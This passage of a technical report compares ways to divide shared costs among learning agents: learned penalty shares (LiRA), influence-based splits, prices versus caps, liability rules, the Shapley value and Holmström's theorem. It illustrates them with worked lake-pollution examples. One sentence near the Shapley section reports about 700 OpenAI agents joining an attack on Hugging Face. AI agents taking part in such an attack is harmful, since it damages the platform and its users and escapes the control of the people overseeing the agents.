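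Unequal penalties can also help agents coordinate. Cao and colleagues begin with two robots that meet in a narrow corridor, one of them carrying an urgent package. If waiting costs the loaded robot 5 and the other 1, and the collision penalty is 10 for each, there are two equilibria, and in one of them the loaded robot waits. If the penalty is instead 4 for the loaded robot and 16 for the other, the loaded robot always goes first and the other gives way. Theorem 1 does not cover this case because its assumptions allow only one equilibrium for each set of shares.

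A third possibility is that unequal shares speed up learning that has not finished. LiRA is designed for this situation because it evaluates shares by their effect on agents that are still learning.

### Choosing shares by looking ahead

LiRA adjusts the shares in repeated cycles:

1. It makes M copies of the agents in their current state.
2. It trains each copy for q updates under the current shares, collecting new data each time.
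3. It measures each copy's welfare in further episodes, using the original rewards.
4. It estimates how a small change in the shares would have altered that welfare, adjusts the shares and discards the copies.
5. It trains the real agents for u updates under the new shares.

Let φ stand for the parameters that set the shares and W for the welfare of a copy after its q updates. The gradient in step 4 is

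E[ dW/dφ ] + E[ W · (s₀ + s₁ + … + s_{q−1}) ]

The first term follows the effect of the shares through the learning updates while holding the collected data fixed, much as LIO does for payments. The second term accounts for changes in the data, because each update alters the agents' policies and so changes the experience they collect for the next one. In this term, sₜ measures how the probability of batch t depends on the shares. The first batch comes from policies that the new shares have not yet affected, so the second term contributes only if q is at least 2.

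These copies add a lot of training, with 16 lookahead updates for every 10 real ones in CityLearn and 40 for every 5 in Harvest.

### Results on four tasks

Cao and colleagues compared LiRA with equal shares and with a method that learns a separate multiplier for each agent. The table gives means and standard deviations over three training seeds, or six for MetaDrive.

| Task and measure | Budget | Equal shares | Separate multipliers | LiRA |
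|---|---|---|---|---|
| CityLearn, welfare (thousands) | – | −16.87 ± 3.04 | −16.87 ± 3.04 | −14.51 ± 1.66 |
| CityLearn, demand above grid cap (kWh) | 28.76 | 28.44 ± 5.97 | 28.44 ± 5.97 | 28.73 ± 7.48 |
| MABIM, welfare (millions) | – | −596.31 ± 5.00 | −597.27 ± 3.76 | −591.36 ± 4.48 |
| MABIM, first rejection cost (millions) | 20.35 | 21.51 ± 0.25 | 21.56 ± 0.23 | 21.30 ± 0.18 |
| MABIM, second rejection cost (thousands) | 32.69 | 27.71 ± 2.31 | 27.54 ± 2.21 | 28.68 ± 0.90 |
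| Harvest, welfare | – | 42.73 ± 12.22 | 44.73 ± 3.79 | 50.27 ± 2.53 |
| Harvest, shared cost | 68 | 33.24 ± 10.08 | 33.38 ± 5.18 | 36.82 ± 2.40 |
| MetaDrive, welfare | – | 49.72 ± 22.20 | 60.94 ± 13.45 | 64.26 ± 19.98 |
| MetaDrive, safety events per 1,000 steps | 1.00 | 1.017 ± 0.343 | 1.337 ± 1.466 | 0.890 ± 0.407 |

LiRA has the highest mean welfare in every task, but the evidence for each gain is weak. If we treat the runs as independent, its lead over equal shares is only 1.0 to 1.3 standard errors. The methods used matching seeds, so a seed-by-seed comparison could be more precise. The budgets also hold only on average. In CityLearn and MetaDrive, the spreads are too wide for every LiRA run to have stayed within budget.

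In CityLearn, three buildings control their cooling, and the shared harm is the district's electricity demand above a grid cap. Separate multipliers gave exactly the same results as equal shares, because they started equal and responded to the same total harm.

Cao and colleagues looked closely at one seed. Under equal shares, building 1 was too cold for 314 of the 719 steps, building 2 was too cold for 232, and building 3 was too warm for 318.

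| | Learned share | Change in electricity use | Change in comfort reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building 1 | 0.395 | −37.6 kWh | +4,430 |
| Building 2 | 0.387 | −32.7 kWh | +480 |
| Building 3 | 0.218 | −18.9 kWh | −30 |

About 90% of the gain came from building 1, which became more comfortable by cooling less. An agent that had finished learning would not have overcooled, because overcooling reduced comfort and added to the penalty. Training lasted only 300 updates of 12 steps each, or about five episodes. The larger share seems to have pushed building 1 towards behaviour its own reward already favoured. Longer training under equal shares might therefore close the gap, but Cao and colleagues do not report that comparison.

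**MABIM** is an inventory simulation in which 400 agents each manage the stock of one product, with caps on rejected orders along two supply links. LiRA raised welfare by less than 1%. The first of the two rejection costs fell slightly but was still about 5% over budget. The multiplier had not yet enforced the cap under any of the methods.

In Harvest, seven agents collected apples under a shared cost of 33 to 37, about half the budget of 68. Theorem 1 concerns binding constraints, so it cannot explain LiRA's gain here. When a constraint doesn't bind, the multiplier should fall to zero, and the shares have no effect on anyone's reward. The multiplier started at 0.3 with a step size of 0.05, so a single measured cost of 62 or less would have brought it to zero. Either the shares mattered early in training or the gain is due to chance.

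Cao and colleagues call the shared cost an "episode-level" cost but don't explain what it measures. It may count apples taken or damage to the patches, for example, so we can learn little about overharvesting from the result. LiRA achieved higher welfare but also had a higher shared cost, which the welfare measure does not subtract.

In **MetaDrive**, four cars share a limit on safety events. Welfare was 29% higher with LiRA than with equal shares, the largest gain of the four, and only LiRA kept the mean event rate within the limit. Drivers affect one another and must settle who gives way, so lasting gains are more plausible here than in CityLearn. However, the results varied widely between seeds.

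### Sensitivity and limits

The CityLearn result also depends on the settings. Cao and colleagues changed one setting at a time from the main values of q = 2, M = 8 and a step size of 0.05 for the shares.

| Setting | Welfare (thousands) | Demand above grid cap (budget 28.76 kWh) |
|---|---|---|
| Main setting | −14.51 ± 1.66 | 28.73 ± 7.48 |
| q = 3 | −18.13 ± 4.42 | 29.34 ± 4.67 |
| q = 4 | −19.03 ± 8.39 | 31.52 ± 4.20 |
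| M = 4 | −16.02 ± 4.05 | 28.91 ± 4.02 |
| M = 12 | −16.68 ± 3.87 | 29.12 ± 2.38 |
| Step size 0.025 | −20.67 ± 7.14 | 32.97 ± 5.65 |
| Step size 0.10 | −15.78 ± 3.76 | 32.75 ± 12.50 |

Three of the six alternatives did worse than equal shares, which scored −16.87, and all six went over budget on average. The search used the same three seeds as the main result, so the main setting may look better than it would on new seeds.

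Cao and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks violate the assumptions of Theorem 1 and that their gradient does not guarantee higher welfare. The shares are also the same in every state, so a building cannot take on a larger share at peak hours. *Learning Safety Burden Allocation by Equilibrium Response* (Cao, 2026) describes a related method in which the shares vary with the state.

### Dividing the cost by influence

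A shared penalty charges each agent for everyone's behaviour. In the lake example, agent 1's penalty is 7 times the total, so it also varies with agent 2's activity. This doesn't change agent 1's best level but makes that level harder to learn.

*SafeDiSTL* (Zheng, Singh and Mangharam, 2026) addresses this by dividing the cost according to each agent's influence. Whenever a violation exceeds the worst so far in the episode, the method splits the increase among the agents in proportion to how strongly each one's action at that moment affects the safety margin, which it calculates by differentiating through a simulator. The multiplier still depends on the undivided cost. Zheng and colleagues tested the method with six seeds per task and compared it with versions that split the cost equally.

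| Task and measure | Best equal-split version | Split by influence |
|---|---|---|
| Moving a package past one obstacle, safe successes | 5.6% ± 7.7 | 35.6% ± 9.6 |
| Two obstacles | 4.1% ± 4.0 | 16.2% ± 11.0 |
| Three obstacles | 0.6% ± 0.7 | 3.5% ± 2.3 |
| Travelling as a connected group, safe successes | 12.0% ± 9.1 | 43.9% ± 4.4 |

In the package task, three agents push one load and share one reward, so the gain comes from easier learning. In the harder cases, the agents often exceeded the cap. With three obstacles, they avoided a violation in 17% of episodes. The equal-split version in the table did so in 71% but rarely reached the goal.

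Equal shares did better than the influence split in a traffic task where six regions send vehicles through a common centre. One equal-split version completed 79% as many trips as unconstrained agents, compared with 71% for the influence split, and both almost eliminated overloading.

Dividing the penalty by influence can also distort the outcome. The shared cost already responds more to the actions of an agent with more influence, so giving that agent a larger share counts its influence twice. In the earlier version of the lake where agent 1's waste counts double, equal shares under a cap of 5.5 on the weighted total lead to the best levels, 1 and 3.5, and welfare of 21.75. Splitting by influence gives agent 1 two thirds of the penalty, which shuts its factory and lowers welfare to 19.25. The method also ignores the direction of influence, as Zheng and colleagues note, so an agent steering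 the load away from an obstacle can be penalized as much as one pushing it closer.

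## Choosing between a price and a cap under uncertainty

In the lake example, a charge of 7 per unit and a tradable cap of 7 both lead to welfare of 39. To calculate either the charge or the cap, the planner has to know how much the agents gain from their activity. If the planner's estimate is wrong, a fixed price lets total activity differ from the planned total, while a fixed cap keeps activity at that total even if a different one would be better.

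### Weitzman's comparison

Weitzman (1974), in *Prices vs. Quantities*, worked out which of these mistakes costs more. The argument has four premises:

- The planner chooses before learning the agents' true benefits and has to live with the choice for some time.
- The planner may use only one fixed price or one fixed cap. Weitzman accepted that a whole schedule of prices could do better but considered it too complicated to draw up and follow.
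- The planner knows how steep the marginal benefit and marginal damage curves are. The error moves the whole marginal benefit curve up or down.
- Errors about the damage are unrelated to errors about the benefits.

Let b be the amount by which the agents' marginal benefit falls with each extra unit of total activity, and m the amount by which the marginal damage rises. Let σ² be the average squared error in the planner's estimate of the marginal benefit. Expected welfare under the best price, minus expected welfare under the best cap, is then

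Δ = σ²(b − m) / (2b²)

The price does better than the cap if marginal benefit is steeper than marginal damage, and worse if marginal damage is steeper. Errors about the damage do not appear in the formula because they cause the same loss under both methods.

The formula follows from comparing total welfare under the price and under the cap. Suppose marginal benefit turns out to be e higher than expected. Activity doesn't change under the cap, but under the price it rises by e/b, which brings marginal benefit back down to the price. The first extra unit adds e to welfare, and each further unit adds b + m less than the one before. Together, the extra units add e²/b − (b + m)e²/(2b²), which simplifies to e²(b − m)/(2b²). Averaging over the possible errors replaces e² with σ².

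### Both agents gain more than expected

Suppose both factories' marginal benefits turn out to be 3 higher than the planner thought, so they start at 15 and 12. The best levels are now 6 and 3, which total 9 and give welfare of 63.

Under a price of 7, the factories expand to 8 and 5, so the total is 13 and welfare is 51. Under a tradable cap of 7, they stay at 5 and 2, and welfare is 60. The multiplier method counts as a cap here because it would raise the penalty from 7 to 10 and keep the total at 7, which also gives welfare of 60.

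The formula predicts this gap of 9. When the agents share a cap efficiently, each takes half of any extra unit, so their combined marginal benefit falls by only ½ per unit (b = ½), while the marginal damage rises by 1 (m = 1). With e = 3, the formula gives −9.

The ranking reverses if each unit does 7 of harm regardless of how many there are. The best total is then 13, which the price of 7 produces, while the cap of 7 loses 9.

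A price is especially risky when the agents' marginal benefit is nearly flat, because a small error in the price causes a large change in activity. Harvest is an extreme case, since an apple is worth one point however many the agent already has. A flat charge of 0.9 per apple cuts the agent's reward to a tenth but leaves its best policy unchanged, while a charge of 1.1 makes every apple a loss. Weitzman also showed that uncertainty about how strongly agents respond to a price favours the cap.

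### Separate and related errors

If agent 1's marginal benefit is 3 higher and agent 2's is unchanged, the best levels are 7 and 1, with welfare of 57. A price of 7 gives 54, and so do fixed quotas of 5 and 2. The price lets the total grow too far, and the quotas stop agent 1 from taking over some of agent 2's share. A tradable cap partly avoids both problems and gives 56.25.

Weitzman found that, in general, prices do better relative to fixed quotas when agents' errors are independent, because a price shifts activity to whoever gains most from it. Trading permits gives a cap the same advantage. When errors are independent, the planner can also choose a price or a quota separately for each activity. In Weitzman's example, the planner sets a quota for fish from a large lake, where the cost of catching one more hardly changes, and a price for fish from a small pond, where that cost rises steeply.

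Errors in estimated benefits and damage may also be correlated. Suppose a heatwave raises both factories' marginal benefits and the marginal damage by 3. The best total is still 7. The cap gives welfare of 39, while the price lets the total rise to 13 and gives welfare of 12.

### A cap with a price ceiling and floor

*Effluent charges and licenses under uncertainty* (Roberts and Spence, 1976) combines a price with a cap. The planner issues tradable permits, sells extra ones at a ceiling price, and buys back unused ones at a floor price.

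In the lake example, the planner could issue seven permits with a price floor of 5 and a price ceiling of 9. If both marginal benefits are 3 higher than expected, permits would otherwise trade at 10, so the factories buy two more from the planner at 9. The total rises to 9, which is the best level. If both are 3 lower, the factories sell two permits back at 5, and the total falls to 5, also the best level. Errors of up to 2 in either direction leave the total at 7, which reduces welfare by at most 1.33.

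The ceiling protects less well against larger errors. If both marginal benefits are 6 higher, the best total is 11, but the factories buy permits until the total reaches 15. Welfare is then 12 below its maximum, the same loss as under the cap alone. The planner could limit this loss by raising the ceiling in steps as the total grows.

### A charge that follows the damage curve

With enough steps, the price at each total would equal the marginal damage there. Kaplow and Shavell argue in *On the Superiority of Corrective Taxes to Quantity Regulation* (2002) that the planner should use the whole marginal damage curve from the start. They object to Weitzman's premise that a charge must be one fixed number, since a planner can publish a schedule as governments do with income tax tables.

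For a single polluter, the schedule equals the harm, so the planner can set it without knowing the polluter's benefits. Choosing the best fixed price or cap requires knowing the likely range of those benefits.

With several agents, each agent's marginal rate has to depend on everyone's activity, as it does under the difference charge. If both marginal benefits in the lake example are 3 higher, agent 1 stops where 15 − x₁ = X and agent 2 stops where 12 − x₂ = X, which gives levels of 6 and 3 and welfare of 63.

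| Welfare under each method | Benefits as expected | Both marginal benefits 3 higher | Only agent 1's 3 higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best outcome | 39 | 63 | 57 |
| Price of 7 | 39 | 51 | 54 |
| Fixed quotas of 5 and 2 | 39 | 60 | 54 |
| Tradable cap of 7 | 39 | 60 | 56.25 |
| Tradable cap of 7, floor of 5 and ceiling of 9 | 39 | 63 | 56.25 |
| Charge following the damage curve | 39 | 63 | 57 |

The figures for the last row assume that the agents have adjusted to one another. A polluter does not know the total when it acts, so it does not know its rate. Kaplow and Shavell expect firms to predict the rate quite accurately after a modest number of periods, much as they predict the price of their supplies. If each factory starts at its old level and repeatedly moves to its best response to the other's last choice, the total goes from 7 to 10, 8.5 and 9.25, and converges to 9. But with five such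 factories, the error would double each round, so the agents would have to adjust in smaller steps.

A permit market can produce the same result if each permit carries a fee equal to the marginal damage of the unit it covers. The fee is 4 for using the fourth permit and 9 for using the ninth. If both factories' marginal benefits are 3 higher, they use nine permits. The fourth permit then sells for 5 and the ninth for nothing, so the price and fee of every permit add up to 9.

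Kaplow and Shavell also question the premise that the planner cannot revise a fixed price. A planner who sets a price of 7 and sees a total of 13 can infer that the benefits are higher than expected. If the planner knows the slopes, one correction to a price of 9 is enough. Permit prices provide the same information, but fixed quotas provide none. Weitzman had already conceded that the comparison doesn't matter if planners can revise their choice continually and agents respond at once. If there are only a few agents, however, each may hold back or expand to influence the next price.

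### When a designer can use such a charge

In a simulator, the designer often knows the damage function and can observe the total activity. The reward program runs after all the agents have acted, so it can calculate each agent's charge from the joint action. *Spatial Pattern Formation from Multi-Agent Learning in Public Goods Dilemmas* (2026) uses a toll of this kind, which charges an agent for the crowding it causes the others on its patch. The toll needs only the number of agents there, and it does not cover the agent's effect on the public good that they produce and consume.

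The agents may not observe enough to respond well. If agent 1's marginal benefit rises by 3 and agent 2 cannot observe the change, agent 2 stays at 2 while agent 1 moves to 6.5. Welfare is then 56.25, no better than under a tradable cap, until agent 2 learns from its charges that the total has risen.

If the designer can measure each agent's activity but cannot make one agent's charge depend on what the others do, it can charge each agent a price that rises with that agent's own activity. *Simple Pricing Schemes for Pollution Control with Asymmetric Information* (Kennedy, Laplante and Whittington, 2010) studies such schedules. When all agents face the same rising schedule, larger polluters pay more for their next unit than smaller ones, which divides the activity inefficiently among them. The best schedule is therefore flatter when agents visibly differ more. It is steeper when the designer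 is less certain about total benefits.

The schedule can be simple. *Using Machine Learning to Compute Constrained Optimal Carbon Tax Rules* (2025) found that a tax that rises linearly with cumulative emissions improved welfare by 0.42%. Making the tax also depend on carbon intensity and climate tipping raised the gain only to 0.45%.

### When the damage estimate is wrong

A planner who is unsure of the damage can set the charge at each total equal to the expected damage. Kaplow and Shavell prove that this gives the highest possible expected welfare, as long as the damage and the agents' benefits are unrelated. They add that a cap cannot do better on average, because it is itself a schedule that charges nothing below the limit and a prohibitive amount above it.

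It can do better in the worst case. Suppose both marginal benefits are again 3 higher than expected, and the waste is equally likely to be harmless or to do X² of harm, so the expected harm is still X²/2.

| Method | Total activity | Welfare if harmless | Welfare if harm is X² | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price of 7 | 13 | 135.5 | −33.5 | 51 |
| Tradable cap of 7 | 7 | 84.5 | 35.5 | 60 |
| Charge following the expected damage | 9 | 103.5 | 22.5 | 63 |

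The charge does best on average, but the cap loses least if the waste turns out to be harmful. A designer who cannot accept a large loss in that case might reasonably prefer the cap.

Kang (2026), in a paper also called *Prices vs. Quantities*, makes this preference precise for a planner who knows the average harm per unit of activity but not which agents do more harm per unit. The planner may use any schedule that depends on an agent's own activity and judges each schedule by its worst case. If the planner has no idea who does more harm, the best schedule is a ceiling on each agent's activity with no charge below it. In the worst case, the most active agents do all the harm, so only the highest activity level matters. Restricting activity below that level loses benefits without improving the worst case.

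Kang's argument applies to the two factories with their original benefits. Suppose one factory's waste does 14 of harm per unit and the other's does none, and the planner cannot tell which is which. A charge of 7, the average harm, leads to levels of 5 for factory 1 and 2 for factory 2. Welfare is then −6.5 if factory 1 is the harmful one and 35.5 if factory 2 is. A ceiling of 3.5 each gives welfare of 12.25 in both cases. The charge is still slightly better on average, at 14.5.

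The ceiling works only if the agents cannot trade their allowances, because trade would return them to 5 and 2. *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities* similarly finds that fixed quotas can beat tradable ones when the regulated activities are not perfect substitutes. Kang finds that if the planner knows heavier users tend to do less harm per unit, a uniform charge equal to the average harm is best even in the worst case.

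### Collapse thresholds

Weitzman's argument favours a cap most strongly when the damage curve is extremely steep at one point, as it is for a resource that can collapse. His examples are the pollution level at which a river becomes unfit for swimming and an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of aircraft. Ordering airlines to supply the planes may be wasteful, but offering a price and getting too few would be a disaster.

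Suppose the lake's fish die if the total exceeds 10, which adds 100 to the harm. Under a price of 7, the total exceeds 10 if both marginal benefits are more than 1.5 higher than expected. If both are 3 higher, welfare falls to −49 under the price but is still 60 under the cap of 7.

A charge can prevent the collapse only if it includes the jump in harm. The marginal damage measured just below the threshold is about 10, which excludes the jump of 100 at the threshold. If the planner thinks the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 8 and 12, each further unit in that range has a one-in-four chance of killing the fish and should carry an extra charge of 25. Neither factory would pay that, so the charge would act as a cap of 8.

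Learning agents may still cross the threshold before they learn about the charge. The damage is small in a simulator that restarts after each episode but could be permanent elsewhere. A cap prevents the crossing only if it holds at every step, unlike the average limits that multipliers enforce. *Learning Multi-Timescale Interventions under Safety and Resource Constraints* (Mguni, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that enforces a hard budget for a single agent. The method shows the agent its remaining budget and removes any action that would exceed it.

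In the fishery in *Kant-Q* (2026), a full lake holds 20 tons of fish per agent, and whatever remains after each month's catch doubles, up to that limit. If every agent takes 10 tons a month, the lake stays full and each catches 120 tons in a year. If every agent asks for 15, the lake is empty in the second month and the agents have caught an average of 25 tons each. If a price is slightly too low to keep agents at 10 tons a month, they could therefore lose most of their catch.

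A weak penalty can also fail completely. *Proactive Incentive Regulation in Multi-Agent Systems with Environmental Feedback* (2026) models agents whose behaviour depletes or restores a shared resource. When the resource is abundant and the fine is smaller than what an agent gains by defecting against a cooperator, the only stable outcome is that everyone defects and the resource runs out.

A fixed cap is not always the better choice when there is a threshold, because the safe amount can change. In the *Kant-Q* fishery, a quota of 10 tons each would empty a lake that had fallen to 10 tons per agent. Jensen and Vestergaard (2003) report a later result of Weitzman's, that a tax on the catch is better than tradable quotas when the planner is unsure how the fish stock renews itself. As fish become scarcer, each one costs more to catch, and with a suitable tax fishing becomes unprofitable while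 enough fish remain to breed. Under a fixed quota, agents catch as many fish in a bad year as in a good one. The tax works only if scarcity raises the cost of fishing. It does not in the *Kant-Q* fishery, where an agent just asks for a number of tons.

### Evidence from learning agents

A search of papers from 2025 and 2026 found no study that trains agents under a fixed price and under a fixed cap and compares welfare when the agents' benefits change. The search did not cover work on road tolls and tradable driving credits.

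*Physical-Risk-Aware Decentralized Agents for Constrained Vehicle Communications* (Peng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), the closest study found for this report, compares fixed penalties with penalties that the algorithm adjusts to meet a set of limits. It simulates eight vehicles that each choose a radio channel and a transmission power every 10 milliseconds. Vehicles that choose the same channel interfere with each other. After 500 training episodes, vehicles with adjusted penalties delivered 66% of their messages, and those with fixed penalties delivered none. Neither group met the limits. When a filter corrected the vehicles' choices before they transmitted, both groups delivered about 92% of their messages. All five runs with adjusted penalties met the limits, compared with four of the five with fixed penalties.

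The fixed penalties may have failed for reasons other than being fixed. Peng and colleagues chose them after testing only four settings on one random seed. The adjusted version also applied its penalty for channel conflicts directly to each vehicle's channel probabilities, whereas the fixed version applied it only through the reward. When Peng and colleagues removed this direct penalty but kept adjusting the others, delivery again fell to zero.

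## Liability: dividing a joint harm among its causes

Under liability, the planner waits until a harm has happened and then charges the agents that caused it. A corrective charge can apply as soon as an agent acts, based on the harm the planner expects. With liability, the planner doesn't have to predict how likely an accident is, but it must notice the harm, trace its causes and decide how much each agent owes.

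### Strict liability and negligence

In *Liability for Accidents*, Shavell (2008) distinguishes two basic rules. Under strict liability, an agent pays for any harm it causes. Under negligence, it pays only if it took less care than the court's standard requires. Negligence is the more common rule in law, and strict liability applies mainly to especially dangerous activities, such as using explosives.

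Suppose an agent spends c on care, and an accident that does harm h happens with probability p(c), which falls as c rises. The best level of care minimises c + p(c)h. Under strict liability, this sum is the agent's own expected cost, so it chooses that level. If the court sets the negligence standard at the same level, spending more gains the agent nothing. Spending less makes it liable, so its expected cost is again c + p(c)h, which is more than it would spend by meeting the standard. Both rules therefore lead to the best level of care. Under strict liability the court has to observe only the harm, but under negligence it must also observe the care taken and calculate the best level.

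Strict liability and negligence differ in how much activity they allow, a distinction that Shavell (1980) developed in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*. Suppose a delivery robot has a 10% chance on each trip of an accident that does 50 of harm. Driving slowly reduces its reward by 1 per trip and lowers the chance to 2%, so the expected harm falls from 5 to 1. The robot drives slowly under either rule. Under negligence, driving slowly frees it from liability, so it will make a trip worth 1.5, even though the lost reward and expected harm total 2 and the trip lowers welfare. Under strict liability, it is also charged for any harm it does, so it skips the trip.

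In the lake example, the harmful choice is the activity level itself, so a negligence standard has to limit activity, to 5 for agent 1 and 2 for agent 2. *Joint and Multiple Tortfeasors* (Landes and Posner, 1980) and *Sharing Damages Among Multiple Tortfeasors* (Kornhauser and Revesz, 1989) analyse the economics of harms with several wrongdoers, or "tortfeasors". In the second paper, Kornhauser and Revesz found that several of the rules courts use to divide damages are inefficient. Their later paper, *Joint Tortfeasors* (1998), uses the example of two firms that dump waste in one landfill. If one firm keeps to its standard and the other exceeds it, the second pays for the whole increase in harm. That increase is larger than its gain, because the standards already maximise welfare. For the same reason, if both firms exceed their standards, at least one pays more than it gains.

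This result requires joint liability, under which a negligent firm also pays the share of a firm that met its standard. Without it, each firm pays only in proportion to its own waste. At levels of 5 and 2, another unit of waste in the lake adds 7 to the harm, but agent 1 would pay only 5 of that and agent 2 only 2. The unit is worth 7 to either agent, so both would exceed their standards.

The planner has to know the agents' benefits to set the standards, just as it does to set individual quotas. The form of the penalty also affects learning. If the penalty covers all the harm and not just the increase, agent 1's penalty jumps from 0 to 24.5 as it passes its standard of 5. An agent that still takes random actions during training would learn to stay well below the standard. Shavell describes a similar effect in courts, where mistakes in judging care can lead people to take too much care.

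### Three ways to divide the lake's harm

Strict liability has no standard, so the planner needs an attribution rule to divide the harm. An equal split charges each factory X²/4. The factories then face the same incentives as if each suffered half the harm, so total activity is 10.5 and welfare is 29.8.

A proportional split charges agent 1 the fraction x₁/X of the harm:

(x₁/X) · X²/2 = x₁X/2 = x₁²/2 + x₁x₂/2

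The next unit raises this charge by x₁ + x₂/2. The two agents therefore stop where

- 12 − x₁ = x₁ + x₂/2
- 9 − x₂ = x₂ + x₁/2

Adding these gives 21 = 2.5X, so X = 8.4, with x₁ = 5.2 and x₂ = 3.2. Welfare is 37.3.

The Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory, gives the same charges here. The planner imagines the agents arriving one at a time, charges each for the harm its arrival adds, and averages over all possible orders. If agent 1 arrives first, it adds x₁²/2. If it arrives second, it adds (x₁ + x₂)²/2 − x₂²/2 = x₁²/2 + x₁x₂. The average is x₁²/2 + x₁x₂/2, which is the proportional charge. The two rules agree because the harm is quadratic. If the harm were X³, with x₁ = 5 and x₂ = 2, the total harm would be 343, and agent 1 would owe 245 under the proportional split and 230 under the Shapley value.

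The planner could also charge each factory the full harm, X²/2. Each factory then counts the whole marginal damage, so they settle at 5 and 2, but together they pay twice the harm.

| Rule | x₁ | x₂ | Harm | Agents pay | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 6.75 | 3.75 | 55.1 | 55.1 | 29.8 |
| Proportional split or Shapley value | 5.2 | 3.2 | 35.3 | 35.3 | 37.3 |
| Full harm to each | 5 | 2 | 24.5 | 49 | 39 |
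| Difference charge | 5 | 2 | 24.5 | 34.5 | 39 |
| Negligence with joint liability | 5 | 2 | 24.5 | 0 | 39 |

The gap between the two budget-balanced rules widens as the number of agents grows. With n identical factories, each factory takes into account only 1/n of the marginal damage under an equal split. Under the proportional split, it takes into account (n + 1)/(2n) of the damage, which never falls below half.

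Charging every agent the full harm can also drive out worthwhile activity. Agent 2 earns 16 but pays 24.5. If idle agents paid nothing, agent 2 would shut down, agent 1 would expand to 6, and welfare would fall to 36. Under the difference charge, agent 2 pays 12, keeps 4 and stays open. Shavell gives a similar reason for the legal principle that parties pay only for losses they caused. If a polluting firm had to pay for every cancer in its area, including those with other causes, it might give up worthwhile production.

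### Holmström's theorem

The equal split fails because no rule for dividing a team's output makes the best effort levels an equilibrium if the members' pay always adds up to that output and nobody can observe how hard each member works. This is the main theorem of *Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmstrom, 1982), and Border (2004) gives a full proof in notes of the same title.

For a shared harm H and smooth charges, the argument is short:

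1. Agent i pays an amount that depends only on H, and the payments of all n agents add up to H.
2. Agent i takes full account of the harm only if its payment rises by 1 when H rises by 1.
3. If this holds for every agent, total payments rise by n.
4. Total payments equal H, so they rise by only 1, which is a contradiction unless n = 1.

Border's proof also covers payments that jump at some threshold. Near the best effort levels, a member who slacks saves effort worth about as much as the output the team loses. To deter slacking, that member's pay must fall by about the same amount. Since nobody knows who slacked, every member's pay must fall this much, so the total pay of n members would have to fall by about n times the lost output. Under budget balance, it falls only by the lost output.

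Dropping budget balance solves the problem. In Border's example, each member receives a bonus larger than its cost of effort if output reaches the best level, and nothing otherwise. The bonuses add up to less than the output, and an outsider has to keep the rest. Holmström sees this as a reason for firms to have an owner separate from the workers. Budget balance is easy to drop in reward design, because the charges are only numbers in a training signal and nobody has to receive the surplus.

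Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, shows that budget-balanced contracts can sometimes work if team members dislike risk. One such contract, which Rasmusen calls a "massacre", punishes all but one member when output is low. An agent trained to maximise expected reward is indifferent to risk, so such contracts would not help.

The theorem covers rules based only on the total harm. The proportional split also uses each agent's own activity, but Kornhauser and Revesz show that it deters too little whenever marginal damage is rising, because each agent pays for only part of the harm it adds and the other agent pays the rest. When agent 1's activity is 5 and agent 2's is 2, another unit from agent 1 adds 7 of harm, of which agent 1 pays 6 and agent 2 pays 1.

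If the planner can observe each agent's activity and there are at least three agents, some budget-balanced rules give the right incentives. With a third factory on the lake, the difference charges would exceed the harm by x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃. The planner could refund each factory the product of the other two factories' levels, which that factory cannot influence, and the net payments would then add up to the harm. With two factories the excess is x₁x₂, and two refunds that each depend only on the other factory's level cannot add up to that.

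### When no single agent makes the difference

A harm is overdetermined if it would still have happened with any single cause removed. Suppose three agents can each gain 5 by dumping waste, and 30 of damage occurs if at least two of them dump. Welfare is highest, at 5, when exactly one agent dumps. If all three dump, welfare is 15 − 30 = −15.

When all three agents dump, each agent's difference charge is zero, because the other two would have caused the same damage. Each would lose its 5 by stopping, so all three keep dumping.

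Under the Shapley value, the agents again arrive in every possible order. The second to arrive always causes the damage, and each agent is second in a third of the orders, so each owes 10. An agent that dumps ends up with −5, and would get 0 if it stopped. If two agents dump, each owes 15, and again each does better by stopping. If only one agent dumps, it owes nothing, and the others stay out because an agent that joined would owe 15.

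A full charge of 30 eliminates the bad equilibrium only if it applies just to the agents that dump. If every agent is charged 30 whenever the damage occurs, an agent that stops dumping while the others continue is still charged 30 and also loses 5.

| Rule | Agent's payoff if all three dump | Its payoff if it alone stops |
|---|---|---|
| No charge | 5 | 0 |
| Difference charge | 5 | 0 |
| Equal split among all three agents | −5 | −10 |
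| Full harm to all three agents | −25 | −30 |
| Shapley value | −5 | 0 |
| Full harm to each agent that dumps | −25 | 0 |

The Shapley charge does not determine which agent gets to dump. In another equilibrium, each agent dumps about 19% of the time and average welfare is zero, so identical learners may miss part of the possible gain.

The difference charge suits harm that grows with every unit, as in the lake example. The Shapley value or a full charge on each cause suits harm with a threshold that several agents can exceed together. A planner who doesn't know which kind of harm to expect has some reason to prefer the Shapley value. It yields 1.7 less welfare than the difference charge in the lake example but avoids a loss of 20 in the dumping example.

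The Shapley value needs more information, because the planner has to know how much harm each subset of the agents would have done. With 20 agents there are about a million subsets, so in larger groups the planner has to estimate the average from a sample. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), the independent evaluator METR describes a real attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 OpenAI agents joined the attack, and removing any one of them might have changed nothing.

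### Properties that conflict

Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, ask which properties a rule for dividing blame can have at the same time. In their setting the agents share a single reward, and the rule divides blame for the gap between the highest return they could have earned together and the return they did earn. Comparing agents with the best they could have done, rather than with their absence, also makes sense in a game like Cleanup, where agents do harm by failing to act.

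Their main properties are:

- **Validity.** Total blame is no more than the loss.
- **Efficiency.** Total blame equals the loss, which corresponds to budget balance.
- **Rationality.** No group receives more blame than the amount it could have saved by changing its own behaviour.
- **Symmetry.** Agents that contribute equally to the loss receive equal blame.
- **Invariance.** An agent receives no blame if adding it to a group never increases what the group could have saved.
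- **Performance monotonicity.** An agent's blame does not rise when it switches to a policy that does at least as well, given what the others are doing.

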